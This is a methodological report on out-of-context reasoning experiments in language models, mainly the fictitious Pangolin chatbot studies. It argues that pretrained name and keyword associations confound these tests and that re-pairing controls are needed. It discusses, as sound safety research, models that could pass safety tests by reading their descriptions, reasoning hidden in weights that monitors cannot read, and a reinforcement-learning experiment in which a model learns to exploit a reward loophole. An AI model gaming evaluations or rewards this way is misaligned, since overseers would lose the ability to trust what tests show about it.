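# Pretrained name and keyword associations as confounds in out-of-context reasoning tests

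## How prior associations can pass an out-of-context reasoning test

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights (the network's internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a small, chosen dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on sample conversations to make a chatbot, or a researcher might fine-tune it on a few thousand sentences about something that does not exist, to see what the model does with them. When someone later uses the model, the context window consists of their prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

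Evans (2026), who co-wrote much of the research on out-of-context reasoning, describes it in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* as a model reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. In one example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, Swift's birth in 1989 and Cela's prize in the same year, while computing the reply. If it had written out the year first, that would be in-context reasoning.

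The definition requires the reasoning steps to be unwritten, but the facts may appear in the prompt. Evans also counts arithmetic done without written working, where the prompt contains every number. Most of the experiments relevant here are stricter, and closer to what Alexander Meinke and Evans described in *Tell, don't show* (2023), where the model reasons about facts missing from the context window. In this report, the term therefore means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. Meinke and Evans cared about this for safety reasons, because people can monitor reasoning that a model writes out but cannot simply read a plan that exists only in its weights and internal computation.

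In a typical test, researchers invent a fact, fine-tune a model on many phrasings of it, and then ask a question that requires the fact without repeating it. In the best-known case, reported in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023), the training sentences described a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German, and the test prompt gave Pangolin an English question without mentioning German. This is a one-hop test because it requires only one trained fact. A two-hop test requires combining two trained facts. For example, the prompt might mention only the company that makes Pangolin.

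If a model replies in German, it may have reasoned its way to that response or just memorized it. Evans acknowledges, "Often we do not know for sure." The usual precaution is to choose questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorized. Inventing the facts goes further, because no earlier text should contain them. But even when the facts are invented, the model may already have leaned towards the answer. Berglund and colleagues address this in a footnote. Their definition counts an output as out-of-context reasoning when a training document influences it, assuming the model would not have guessed the same answer without that document. This assumption is reasonable, but it is an empirical claim about a particular model, name and question, so researchers can test it.

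### What the model may have known already

A prior is the probability a model gives an answer before the evidence under test has reached it. What counts as the evidence varies with the experiment. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first fine-tuned a model on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it sample replies and asked for its own name. With *f* for the model, *x* for the sample replies, *q* for the question and *c* for the correct chatbot, they required that

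P(f(x, q) = c) > P(f(q) = c).

The right-hand side is the prior, and for Pangolin it was already 49% in GPT-4o, before the model had seen a single reply.

Three kinds of association can give a model an unwanted prior toward an answer. A name cue is an association between a name and an answer that the model held before fine-tuning. In an obvious hypothetical case, researchers teach a model that the chatbot Fritz answers in German, but the untrained model (the pretrained model before the experiment's fine-tuning) would already have written some of Fritz's replies in German. A keyword cue is a word in the training text or the test prompt that already suggests the task or the answer, such as "Vienna" in an English question meant to test whether Pangolin answers in German. A wording cue is a feature of the question, such as its format or answer options, that favours one answer regardless of the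 fine-tuning. For example, "Does Pangolin answer in German, yes or no?" is a poor test for a model that tends to say yes.

Published work on related questions suggests that small details of wording can have effects this large. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a keyword's probability before training predicted how far the word spread afterwards into answers where it did not belong. For instance, a model that had learned the invented fact that vermilion is the colour of joy went on to give vermilion as the colour of sand. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), replies that opened with "Okay" tended to contain worked-out reasoning in the training data. When the experimenters renamed "Okay" to "Chicken" in that data, accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 0.020 to 0.375. The word's effect came from the text around it in training,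 and a researcher who looked only at the prompt would not have guessed it. Both results show that cues can be strong, but not how strong they were in any given out-of-context test.

Not all pretrained knowledge contaminates the test. The Pangolin test relies on the model already knowing how to write German, since sentences announcing that a chatbot speaks German do not teach the model German grammar. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were familiar to GPT-3 from pretraining and that tasks with no examples there would make a harder test, but this familiarity does not make a pass spurious. Missing knowledge can also make a model fail even when it has made the right connection. For example, another of their chatbots gives a country's international calling code, and a model may connect that chatbot with calling codes but still fail because it does not know the code for Zimbabwe.

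Knowing how to do a task is different from knowing which task goes with a name. Roughly, only the second can explain why a model responds differently to different names. Skill in German is equally available whichever chatbot the prompt mentions, so it cannot explain why Pangolin should get more German than Albatross, but a name cue can. In a one-hop test, the name is supposed to carry information, since it is the only thing the prompt and the training sentences have in common. It becomes a confound when it carries information that the training sentences did not supply.

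### Four comparisons

Experimenters have four main ways to find out how much of a score comes from the trained facts. Three are subtractions, illustrated below with invented figures.

| Model | Name in the prompt | Replies in German (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Pangolin | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on all the sentences | Pangolin | 40% |
| Fine-tuned on all the sentences | Another chatbot | 30% |
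| Fine-tuned without the Pangolin sentences | Pangolin | 5% |

The untrained baseline is the model's score on the same test questions before fine-tuning. Here it is 2%, so the gain is 38 points. This comparison takes the least work, and it catches any prior association strong enough to show up in the replies. However, it doesn't separate the effects of the many things that fine-tuning changes at once. For example, the dataset probably describes other chatbots too, perhaps one that speaks French, and it gets the model used to a certain style of document.

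For the facts-removed control, the experimenters fine-tune a second model on the same data without the facts under test. It answers in German 5% of the time, 35 points less than the model trained on the full data. The rise from 2% to 5% came from the rest of the dataset. Berglund and colleagues trained a similar control in one experiment by deleting every description of Pangolin. This is a good control, but the results in the table do not yet show that the model learned that Pangolin speaks German.

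The fine-tuned model gives the target answer 30% of the time when the prompt asks about a different name. This is the wrong-name baseline, and it means that only 10 of the 40 points are specific to Pangolin. In this example, the Pangolin sentences mostly made the model speak German more often, whichever name the prompt used.

The general drift towards German arguably counts as out-of-context reasoning, because the model was given only descriptions of German-speaking and then spoke German, which takes real generalization. The 35 points support this claim, but they don't show that the model retrieved the right fact for the right chatbot, which is what most readers will take a passed test to mean and what a two-hop test depends on.

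The way fine-tuning changes a model gives a reason to expect this kind of drift. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. They then examined the add-on's contributions at 40 positions across two texts, one from the training set and one an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost always lay along the same line. In many cases, then, fine-tuning had amounted to a constant push, known as a steering vector, towards a concept such as caution, whatever the text was about. A model with a constant push towards German will speak German whether it is answering as Pangolin or as anyone else.

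Two details in the same paper complicate this explanation. For tasks built on codenames, the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly acted only at the codename, so the steering was tied to a name by design. They also found that a fixed vector, always added at the last position, could produce behaviour that depended on a trigger elsewhere in the prompt. Since a constant vector does not guarantee constant behaviour, there is reason to measure the wrong-name baseline each time rather than infer it from the mechanism.

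The choice of wrong name also matters. If the dataset says that the other chatbot speaks French, its German rate will be low for that reason alone, and the comparison will overstate the effect of the name Pangolin. Using several other names is better than using one. It also helps to test all the names on the untrained model. If Pangolin scored 2% and the others scored zero, then 2 of the 10 name-specific points were present before training.

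The fourth comparison, re-pairing, requires more than subtraction from a single training run. The experimenters assign the same names to different tasks or answers and train again from the start. For example, Albatross becomes the German speaker, and Pangolin gets Albatross's old task. If the model is using the facts it was trained on, it should now answer in German as Albatross. Re-pairing takes more training than the other comparisons. Rotating seven names through seven tasks, the numbers in Berglund and colleagues' main suite, takes seven training runs, not counting repeats to check for chance, which probably explains why subtractions are so tempting.

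### When the prior makes the fact easier to learn

Subtracting the untrained score works on the assumption that the prior is an amount, already sitting in the final score, which one can take away. Sometimes it is. If Fritz got German replies 15% of the time before training and 55% afterwards, 15 points were there at the start, and any reader can see them. But a prior can also change how much the training achieves. Write the final score as

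S_after = S_before + g(a),

where *a* is the strength of the old association between the name and the answer, and *g* is the gain from training. Subtracting S_before leaves g(a), and *a* is still in there.

A second invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the untrained model gives Fritz a German reply with probability 0.1% and gives Pangolin one with probability 0.001%. A hundred test prompts for each name would most likely turn up no German at all, so both untrained baselines come out as zero. Now the experimenters train on "Fritz answers in German", and suppose the effect is a constant push of the kind Wang and colleagues found, the same for both names. Language models turn scores into probabilities in such a way that adding a constant to an answer's score adds the same constant to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Fritz starts at −6.9 and Pangolin at −11.5. Add 6.5 to each:

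- Fritz: −6.9 + 6.5 = −0.4, a probability of about 40%
- Pangolin: −11.5 + 6.5 = −5.0, a probability of about 0.7%

Every baseline comparison now appears to support out-of-context reasoning. The gain over the untrained baseline is 40 points. A facts-removed control would show almost no German, because without the Fritz sentences nothing elicits the old association. The wrong-name baseline is under 1%, so the effect looks almost perfectly specific to Fritz. But the training did exactly the same thing to both names, and the difference between them came from pretraining.

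Re-pairing the names and behaviors exposes the prior association. If the experimenters start again and teach the model that Pangolin answers in German, the same constant push still produces German 40% of the time for Fritz and only 0.7% of the time for Pangolin, contrary to what the model was taught. Real training is unlikely to be this tidy, and a model that partly learned the fact would give results somewhere in between. A researcher with access to the probabilities could also notice before training that German is a hundred times more likely for Fritz (0.1%) than for Pangolin (0.001%). Many of these tests count replies, which hides the difference.

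In that example, the push from training was equal but went further for one name. There is evidence that a model can also learn an association faster when it already has some knowledge of it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Before fine-tuning, the model knew some pairs only latently, meaning that it had the information but did not reliably produce it when giving its single most likely answer. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of fast learning. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts existing probabilities and does not have to discover the association from scratch, though the study did not look inside the model to check. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) similarly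 found that models fit facts they did not know substantially more slowly than facts they did.

Models seem to do correspondingly worse with pairings that conflict with their prior associations. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models premises in the prompt. When a premise added new information, fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 60% and 75% to about 90%. When a premise contradicted what the model already knew, accuracy stayed near chance (50%), and fine-tuning helped only marginally. None of these three studies tested an invented name in an out-of-context test, so extending their findings from medical identifiers to chatbots is an inference, though there is no obvious reason why names would be an exception.

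Another in-context test, from *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), shows most clearly what swapping exposes. A model chose among options that each had a name and a description, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on 951 questions from 69.9% to 86.4%. The fine-tuned model still scored 83.8% with the descriptions deleted and 85.3% with the names replaced by letters. Either source was nearly enough by itself, so accuracy could not show which one the model relied on. *Deneb-Vritra* then moved each name to a different option's description. The fine-tuned model followed the name on 58.8% of items and the description on only 33.1%. Before fine-tuning, it had followed the name on 52.7%, so the training had slightly increased its reliance on names.

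Experimenters who re-pair names and tasks also have to check whether a name suits its particular task or is easy for the model with any task. Imran and colleagues wondered whether their models named Pangolin more successfully than Axolotl or Albatross partly because it takes fewer tokens to write. To test this, experimenters have to give Pangolin a different task as well as moving German to another chatbot. Pangolin should still do well with the new task if the name is easy, but not if it only suited German.

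The alternative is to use names with no relevant associations, such as the random identifiers in some later experiments, so that no pairing is favored in advance. But it is hard to be sure that a name has no such associations. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on BlocksWorld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, with its actions and conditions renamed. The logic of the puzzle stayed the same, but accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 depending on the new names. When the names were random strings, the model explicitly recognized the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the strings back into the familiar actions. The strings presumably meant nothing to the model, but without misleading names, the puzzle's structure was easier to recognize and became a cue itself.

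### Why outsiders have to test behaviour

A simpler check would be to count how often "pangolin" appears near "German" in the pretraining data, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model, whose weights and data are private. Anthropic gave an example of what an insider can find in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on that model's testing. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from a published experiment on an earlier Claude model. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An outsider could have noticed the odd references and suspected the cause, but could not have searched the data to confirm it.

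An invented name stops being free of associations once someone publishes an experiment that uses it. Berglund and colleagues included the sentence "The Pangolin AI answers in German" in a widely read 2023 paper, and Imran and colleagues reused both the name and the behaviour in their 2025 work on GPT-4o. Their control models, which were not trained on the descriptions, did not identify themselves as Pangolin. This rules out a prior association strong enough to show in the replies, but not one that made the pairing easier to learn. Only OpenAI could check whether the 2023 paper was in GPT-4o's training data.

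Outside researchers can only test the model's behaviour, by training it, changing the pairings, and training it again. This requires fine-tuning access, which is about to end for some of the models in this literature. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, including all fine-tuned versions, are due to leave its standard service on January 14. After that, outside researchers will generally be unable to run a missing re-pairing test on those two models. They will still be able to run one on models with downloadable weights, such as the Gemma model that Wang and colleagues used.

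## Chatbots named after animals

Pangolin was one of seven chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented for their 2023 paper. They worried that a model's training data may include a paper describing a safety test it will later face, and that a model able to act on the description might pass without deserving to. As a harmless version of that situation, they fine-tuned models on written descriptions of chatbots and then checked whether the models could behave as described. They used four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two of Meta's LLaMA-1, all base models, which have had no training in following instructions. All six are far weaker than today's models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design has stayed relevant longer, and Imran and colleagues were still using Pangolin and Albatross two years later.

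Each chatbot had one task:

| Chatbot | Task | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answer in German | An everyday request to a chatbot |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | A true-or-false question of fact |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym | An adjective |
| Aardvark | Give the international calling code | A country |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name | A tweet |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment | A fragment of a poem |
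| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | An everyday request to a chatbot |

None of the animals has an obvious connection with its task. The only check on this was the untrained baseline.

### Training on 300 paraphrases

In the first version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on a single sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. The test prompt gave the chatbot's name and an input, and the model wrote the reply. They tested each chatbot on 100 inputs and weighted the tasks equally. The model averaged 2% before fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned model averaged 6%. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

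In the second version, the team used varied sentences instead of repetition. For each chatbot, they wrote five sentences by hand and asked ChatGPT for more, 30 at a time, until they had 300. One example is "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no sentence showed a chatbot performing its task. They also gave ChatGPT a list of required phrases, such as "German" or "AI assistant", and discarded any sentence that lacked one.

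So the wording varied while the keyword stayed the same. This may partly explain why paraphrasing works, since the name and the keyword would be almost the only things Pangolin's 300 sentences had in common. The team didn't test this and left the benefit unexplained. A test would need sentences that imply German without using the word, perhaps by saying that Pangolin talks like a Berliner. Without such sentences, it is hard to tell whether a model absorbed many different descriptions or just linked a name to a word.

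The fine-tuning data also included descriptions of three auxiliary chatbots and 50 worked examples for each. One answers in French. In each example, the chatbot first "thinks" by stating its name and rule, then replies. These examples were meant to let the model learn that descriptions predict behaviour, without seeing examples of the seven tested tasks. The whole set contained 3,150 documents.

Paraphrases were essential. With worked examples but no paraphrases, GPT-3 did no better than the untrained baseline. It reached 17% accuracy with paraphrases alone and 37% with both. Accuracy fell only modestly when the text about the chatbots was mixed with ordinary web text, even when web text made up 80% of the data.

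### Which chatbots the models could play

The 37% is an average over very uneven tasks. These are the scores with paraphrases and worked examples, under the default prompt:

| Chatbot | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka (fixed phrase) | 60% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
| Raccoon (antonyms) | 0% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Aardvark (calling codes) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
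| Narwhal (sentiment) | 10% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Kakapo (names) | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Pangolin (German) | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Albatross (wrong answers) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of these scores | 10% | 36% | 22% | 23% |
| Average without Quokka | 2% | 25% | 13% | 11% |

The 36% is due to rounding in the task scores. For the largest GPT-3, Quokka, Raccoon and Aardvark accounted for 92% of the total, while Pangolin, the best-known example in the field, contributed nothing. The diagram that introduces the test shows a model succeeding as Pangolin and failing as Aardvark, the reverse of what the largest GPT-3 did. Wang and colleagues also illustrate the finding with a Pangolin that replies in German, but only LLaMA-7B, of the six models, produced any German under this prompt.

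Quokka's task is the least convincing of the seven as a test of reasoning, because the correct answer is a fixed phrase that appears in the training sentences. A reader made this point under *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (2023), the forum post in which Berglund and colleagues presented the work, and suspected that the small models had just associated "Quokka" with the phrase. The table supports this for the smallest GPT-3, which scored almost nothing on the other tasks. Without Quokka, LLaMA-13B scores slightly below LLaMA-7B, so the larger model's small advantage in the table came from the fixed phrase. GPT-3's scores still increase with model size when Quokka is excluded.

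By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on Quokka would alone add 14 points to the average, so Quokka might account for nearly all of the 17% for paraphrases alone. It might also account for much less, because the published task-by-task scores cover only the version with worked examples.

The Raccoon and Aardvark tests have a different problem, which is that a model could identify the task from the input alone. Only Aardvark's test used countries, and only Raccoon's used bare adjectives. After training on hundreds of sentences about calling codes, a model might respond to "Zimbabwe" with a calling code whichever animal the prompt names. The untrained baseline would not detect this, because the model would be unlikely to give calling codes before fine-tuning. A wrong-name baseline could detect it, for example by pairing Raccoon's name with a country and checking whether the model still gives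 a calling code. Berglund and colleagues report no such comparison for these tests, so the two highest scores on tasks that required more than repetition do not show that the models used the names.

Pangolin and Quokka are a better pair to compare because their test questions came from the same set of everyday requests and only the names differed. The largest GPT-3 model always gave Quokka's phrase for Quokka and never answered in German for Pangolin. It might have linked Quokka's name to the phrase, or it might have given the phrase for both names. Counting how often Quokka's phrase appeared in the Pangolin replies, which the experimenters already had, would show which happened.

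Behaviour seems to have leaked from one chatbot to another. ChatGPT graded Albatross's answers, and its instructions included a special rule for replies in French and sample replies that included one in French and one in capital letters. Albatross's task calls for neither, but an auxiliary chatbot answered in French. The samples probably came from real outputs, and if so, the model sometimes answered as the wrong chatbot. Another sample reply includes the statement that Albatross is supposed to give incorrect answers, but no incorrect answer.

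That last sample fits the results of a separate test, in which the team asked models to recall each chatbot's description. The test used 50 prompts that were not in the training data, and the team graded answers by checking for keywords. Given enough data, even the smallest models scored close to the maximum. The models had therefore learned which keyword went with which name but had difficulty acting on it, so a weak link between the name and the word "German" is unlikely to explain Pangolin's score of zero.

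Chance levels also differ between the tasks. If about half the poem fragments are positive, a model that wrote "positive" every time would score about 50% as Narwhal, more than any model in the table. A model that answered Albatross's questions at random would often be wrong, which counts as success on that task. Scores near zero on these two tasks mean that the models were mostly answering normally or writing something irrelevant. Because guessing can score so well, even a score of 40% would have been weak evidence of out-of-context reasoning.

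### The effect of the prompt

The wording of the test prompt mattered about as much as anything the experimenters did to the training data. The largest GPT-3, fine-tuned on the same facts and asked about the same names and tasks, scored anywhere from 5% to 42%:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format of the worked examples, with a "thinking" line | 42% |
| Default: states that the chatbot receives an input | 37% |
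| Asks how the chatbot would respond | 34% |
| Bare input, then the chatbot's name | 29% |
| Imitation of Python code | 19% |
| Asks how the chatbot would respond, after an example | 8% |
| Imitation of Python code, after an example | 5% |

The 42% score is a confounded measure of out-of-context reasoning because its prompt format lets the model write out its rule on the "thinking" line before answering, which makes the reasoning in-context. That format is also the only one that appeared in the fine-tuning data. Among the held-out formats, the default prompt scored highest, at 37%. Berglund and colleagues read ten replies per task for each prompt that was not meant to elicit written reasoning, and found no written reasoning in those replies.

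The two lowest scores came from prompts in which the experimenters added, before the test question, an example of an auxiliary chatbot acting on its description. The example was meant to hint that the model should do the same, but scores fell sharply. The experimenters do not explain why. A base model tends to continue whatever pattern it has just seen, so it may have copied the example's task instead of looking for Pangolin's. Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure from this suite reflects the prompt as much as what the model learned.

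Because the original tasks were an ad hoc collection, Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks picked automatically from Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. The procedure kept tasks that a mid-sized GPT-3 could do when the prompt described them, took the best one in each category, and then excluded any whose inputs contained information about the task description, which left ten. The exclusion was a direct attempt to remove keyword cues from the test inputs, and accuracy still rose with model size. In the forum discussion, they cited this replication in reply to the doubt about Quokka, since the new set had no fixed-phrase task and the second-smallest GPT-3 still beat the smallest.

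In the replication, the team tried out different auxiliary examples and kept the two tasks whose examples raised out-of-context accuracy the most. This selection would tend to inflate the scores, though it doesn't obviously explain why larger models would do better. A filter for task descriptions would also presumably let through a bare country name, which can suggest a task without describing it.

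### Is the name just a code word?

A sceptic could argue that experimenters in the one-hop test still give the model its instructions in the prompt, but in code. On this view, fine-tuning has taught the model to treat the word "Pangolin" as the instruction "answer in German", so a prompt containing the word also contains the instruction.

The objection that the name works as a code word is roughly right for a one-hop test, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because the model would have had to learn the code from descriptions alone. The objection also doesn't settle whether the model already associated the name with German.

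The two-hop test replaces the chatbot's name in the prompt with an alias, such as "the AI assistant with the 64k context window". Each chatbot had two aliases. Pangolin's were based on its maker, a fictitious company called Latent, and its context window of 64,000 tokens. Another 200 paraphrased sentences per chatbot linked the aliases to the name without mentioning the task. The worked examples for the auxiliary chatbots included both steps, from alias to name and from name to task, in their "thinking" lines.

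The best average score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B, and scores on most tasks were close to zero under most prompts. The one exception was that GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German when the prompt contained only an input followed by the alias. German did so much better than the other tasks that Berglund and colleagues drew a second graph without it. They argue that the German result "cannot be explained without out-of-context reasoning".

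That is true in the broad sense, which also counts a general drift towards German. But the test had no wrong-name baseline, such as a prompt using another chatbot's alias, so the result cannot show that the model followed the chain from Latent to Pangolin to German.

Two results make it a serious possibility that GPT-3 was answering every chatbot's questions in German. First, Pangolin scored zero on the default wording when the prompt contained its own name, so it is strange that the model did so well when it had to reach the same fact by a harder route. However, the one-hop tests have task-by-task scores only for the default wording, and the bare format may simply suit German better. Second, the largest GPT-3 imitated Quokka perfectly in the one-hop test but scored near zero in this one. Quokka was asked the same questions as Pangolin, so its score would have collapsed if GPT-3 was answering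 them all in German. It would also have collapsed if the model had failed to work out which chatbot the alias meant, so the low score is only a reason to check Quokka's replies.

A keyword may also have helped. Berglund and colleagues state that the document describing the task shares no keywords with the two-hop prompt. But "AI assistant" was among the phrases they required in paraphrases, and the two-hop prompt for the 64k context window also uses it. Although the phrase is too general to identify Pangolin, it could still have made the model more likely to draw on what it had learned about AI assistants, including the use of German.

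The sceptic can also object to the two-hop design. The linking sentences mention the alias and the name in both orders, so the model may have learned them as synonyms, which would make the alias a second code word for the same instruction. The order matters because, as Berglund and colleagues noticed, a model trained on "a is b" does not become more likely to complete "b is" with "a", a failure now known as the reversal curse. With both orders in the data, the model can get from alias to name without reversing anything. But even a chain of two code words joins facts from separate documents, so the two-hop test would answer the objection if models passed it reliably and for the right chatbot. At 9%, with German far ahead of everything else, the result does very little to answer it.

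One suggested improvement is to drop names and train a model on statements that it only speaks German, then see whether it does so whatever the prompt. Removing the code word would remove any name cue, but researchers could no longer check whether the model had retrieved the right fact, because a general drift towards German would count as complete success.

### A reward for speaking German

The most dramatic numbers in the paper come from an experiment with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores the model's own replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Berglund and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could use facts from earlier training to find a loophole in the scoring. They asked LLaMA-7B how Pangolin would review a film in one sentence, and scored each reply *y* as

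R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y).

Here sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more positive reviews, and is_german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The request was in English and mentioned no other language. A model that wrote very positive reviews in English could score almost 1, while one that happened to reply in German could score more than 10.

Before this stage, the team fine-tuned one set of models on descriptions of ten chatbots, two of them with worked examples. The data for the facts-removed control differed by less than 10%. They fine-tuned each version five times and ran reinforcement learning ten times from each fine-tuned model, for 50 runs per version.

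The control models learned to write positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95, but never learned to answer in German. After 500 training steps, the models that had read about Pangolin were answering in German 88% of the time, for a reward of 9.16. Most of the near tenfold gap in reward comes from the 10 in the formula, so it is more informative to compare how often the models answered in German, which was 88% of the time against none.

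This result is much better controlled than the two-hop one. The control models' prompts contained the same name, and the models received the same rewards. They were also trained on descriptions of other chatbots that speak foreign languages, including Barracuda (French) and Narwhal (Spanish in this experiment). The descriptions of Pangolin therefore made the difference, since neither the word "Pangolin" nor a general habit of switching languages was enough to produce German.

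How large a difference they made before the rewards began is a separate question. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces sometimes. Suppose one model writes German once in 200 replies and another once in ten million. The first will soon earn a reward for German, and each reward makes the next more likely. The second will probably never produce a German reply. After a few hundred steps, the two could easily look like the models in this experiment. LLaMA-7B was also the only model that produced any German in the one-hop test (9%), so it was a promising place to look for a loophole of this kind.

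This amplification helps detect small effects, but it would also amplify a small name cue, even one too weak to show up in the control models. The obvious test is to make Narwhal the German speaker, keep the same reward, and rerun the experiment with prompts about Narwhal.

Berglund and colleagues tested the finished models on other names, which gives a kind of wrong-name baseline. In the main text they write that the trained models tend to answer in German even as other chatbots. The appendix shows that German increased for Barracuda and Narwhal, but the effect was about ten times smaller for Barracuda than for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. So the behaviour was mostly specific to Pangolin after training. However, every prompt during reinforcement learning was about Pangolin, so the rewards alone could have made the behaviour specific to that name, whatever the descriptions had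 taught.

The appendix also reports results for the languages that earned no reward. Barracuda's French, for which the training data included worked examples, stayed at about 6% of replies. Narwhal's Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.04 percentage points. Berglund and colleagues see a faint sign that the model was also learning a more general rule, to speak whatever language its description calls for. They stress that the effect is very small. Even after the rise, about one reply in 700 was in Spanish. The low starting rate is at least as interesting, because the model had already trained on some 300 descriptions of a Spanish-speaking Narwhal.

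### TechNews and BusinessNews

Another experiment in the paper also depends on names, in this case those of news sources. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could learn which of two sources to believe. They described 60 chatbots, attributing each description to either "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", which gave different tasks for the same chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no source, which agreed with one of the two and so showed which was right. The models then had to state, but not perform, the tasks of the other 20. An attempt to combine this experiment with the earlier one, so that the models would have to perform the tasks, was inconclusive.

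| How often TechNews was right in training | Answers matching TechNews (SD over five runs) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% (2) |
| 90% | 100% (0) |
| 75% | 92% (6) |
| 50% | 60% (7) |

The models clearly picked up on the sources' reliability. But TechNews was more reliable than BusinessNews in every condition except the last, where the two were equally reliable. In that condition, a model with no preference should match TechNews half the time, but the models matched it 60% of the time on average.

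One possible reason is that a language model may have learned in pretraining to trust TechNews over BusinessNews on the subject of chatbots, as a person who knew nothing about either outlet might well do. Such a name cue should be easiest to see in the 50% condition, because nothing in the fine-tuning data favours either source.

Whether 60% differs meaningfully from 50% depends on what changed between the five runs. If each run was an independent draw, the standard error is 7/√5, or about 3 points, and a 10-point difference would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But if all five runs used the same 20 test chatbots with the same tasks, their results are not independent. Sixty per cent of 20 is 12, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. TechNews may have received a few more of the easily remembered tasks by chance, and every run would have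 repeated that advantage. Berglund and colleagues describe the runs only as repeats of fine-tuning. There is also no score for the untrained model, which might have shown a preference directly.

So this is a hint of a name cue and no more. Even if the cue is real, the main finding would probably survive. Suppose it adds a constant amount to the log-odds of believing TechNews. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41. At 75% reliability the observed 92% corresponds to log-odds of 2.44. Swapping the two names would remove the 0.41 and then count it against the reliable source:

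2.44 − 2 × 0.41 = 1.62, a probability of about 83%.

The models would still usually believe the more reliable source, but less often than the published figure suggests.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) avoided the problem in a closely related project, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by giving famous people random aliases. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with a tag marking its source. One tag always marked definitions that fitted the answers, and the other always marked definitions that did not.

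The tags were random strings of six characters. The team avoided even the word "define", so that the model could not rely on a meaning from pretraining. They also ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags, aliases and groupings of people each time. If the model already associated one string with reliability, that string would have been the reliable tag in some runs and the unreliable tag or absent in others, so its effect should average out.

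In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases. All the definitions were correct, but no questions confirmed them. The model later answered questions about an alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and since the tags were arbitrary strings, it must have come from the first stage of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran the counterpart of the TechNews condition that produced 60%, with uninformative tags that were each right half the time. The model then showed no preference between the tags.

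In a footnote, they also describe training a model with meaningful tags, "is" and "is not", in place of the random strings. The model was trained only on the second-stage definitions, so it had no earlier training on which tag to trust. It still did better with the "is" definitions on questions that asked directly who an alias was, but not on questions about attributes such as the person's country. A meaningful tag can therefore produce part of the effect without any evidence of reliability, which is the reason to suspect "TechNews".

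Even with random tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues got one result they could not explain. When the model had to identify who an alias referred to, it did better with definitions marked by a new tag than with those marked by the tag it had supposedly learned to treat as reliable. Perhaps the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one. However, when they combined the two stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, which counts against this explanation.

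A further experiment used a tiny model with no pretraining, and therefore no name cues. Its aliases stood for numbers, and each tag and alias was a single token that the model had never encountered. The reliable tag still had a weak advantage. However, the model only had to check whether a number appears in a list, which is far simpler than what a chatbot does when it reads about itself.

### The missing re-pairing

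Neither the main text nor the appendices of the chatbot paper describe a run in which the animals exchange tasks. The main one-hop experiment repeats each fine-tuning three times with the same training sentences and test questions, so the error bars show how much the results vary with the random seed, but not how much they would change if Raccoon gave the calling codes. The replication used new tasks, but its description does not list which names went with them, and it reports averages over all the tasks.

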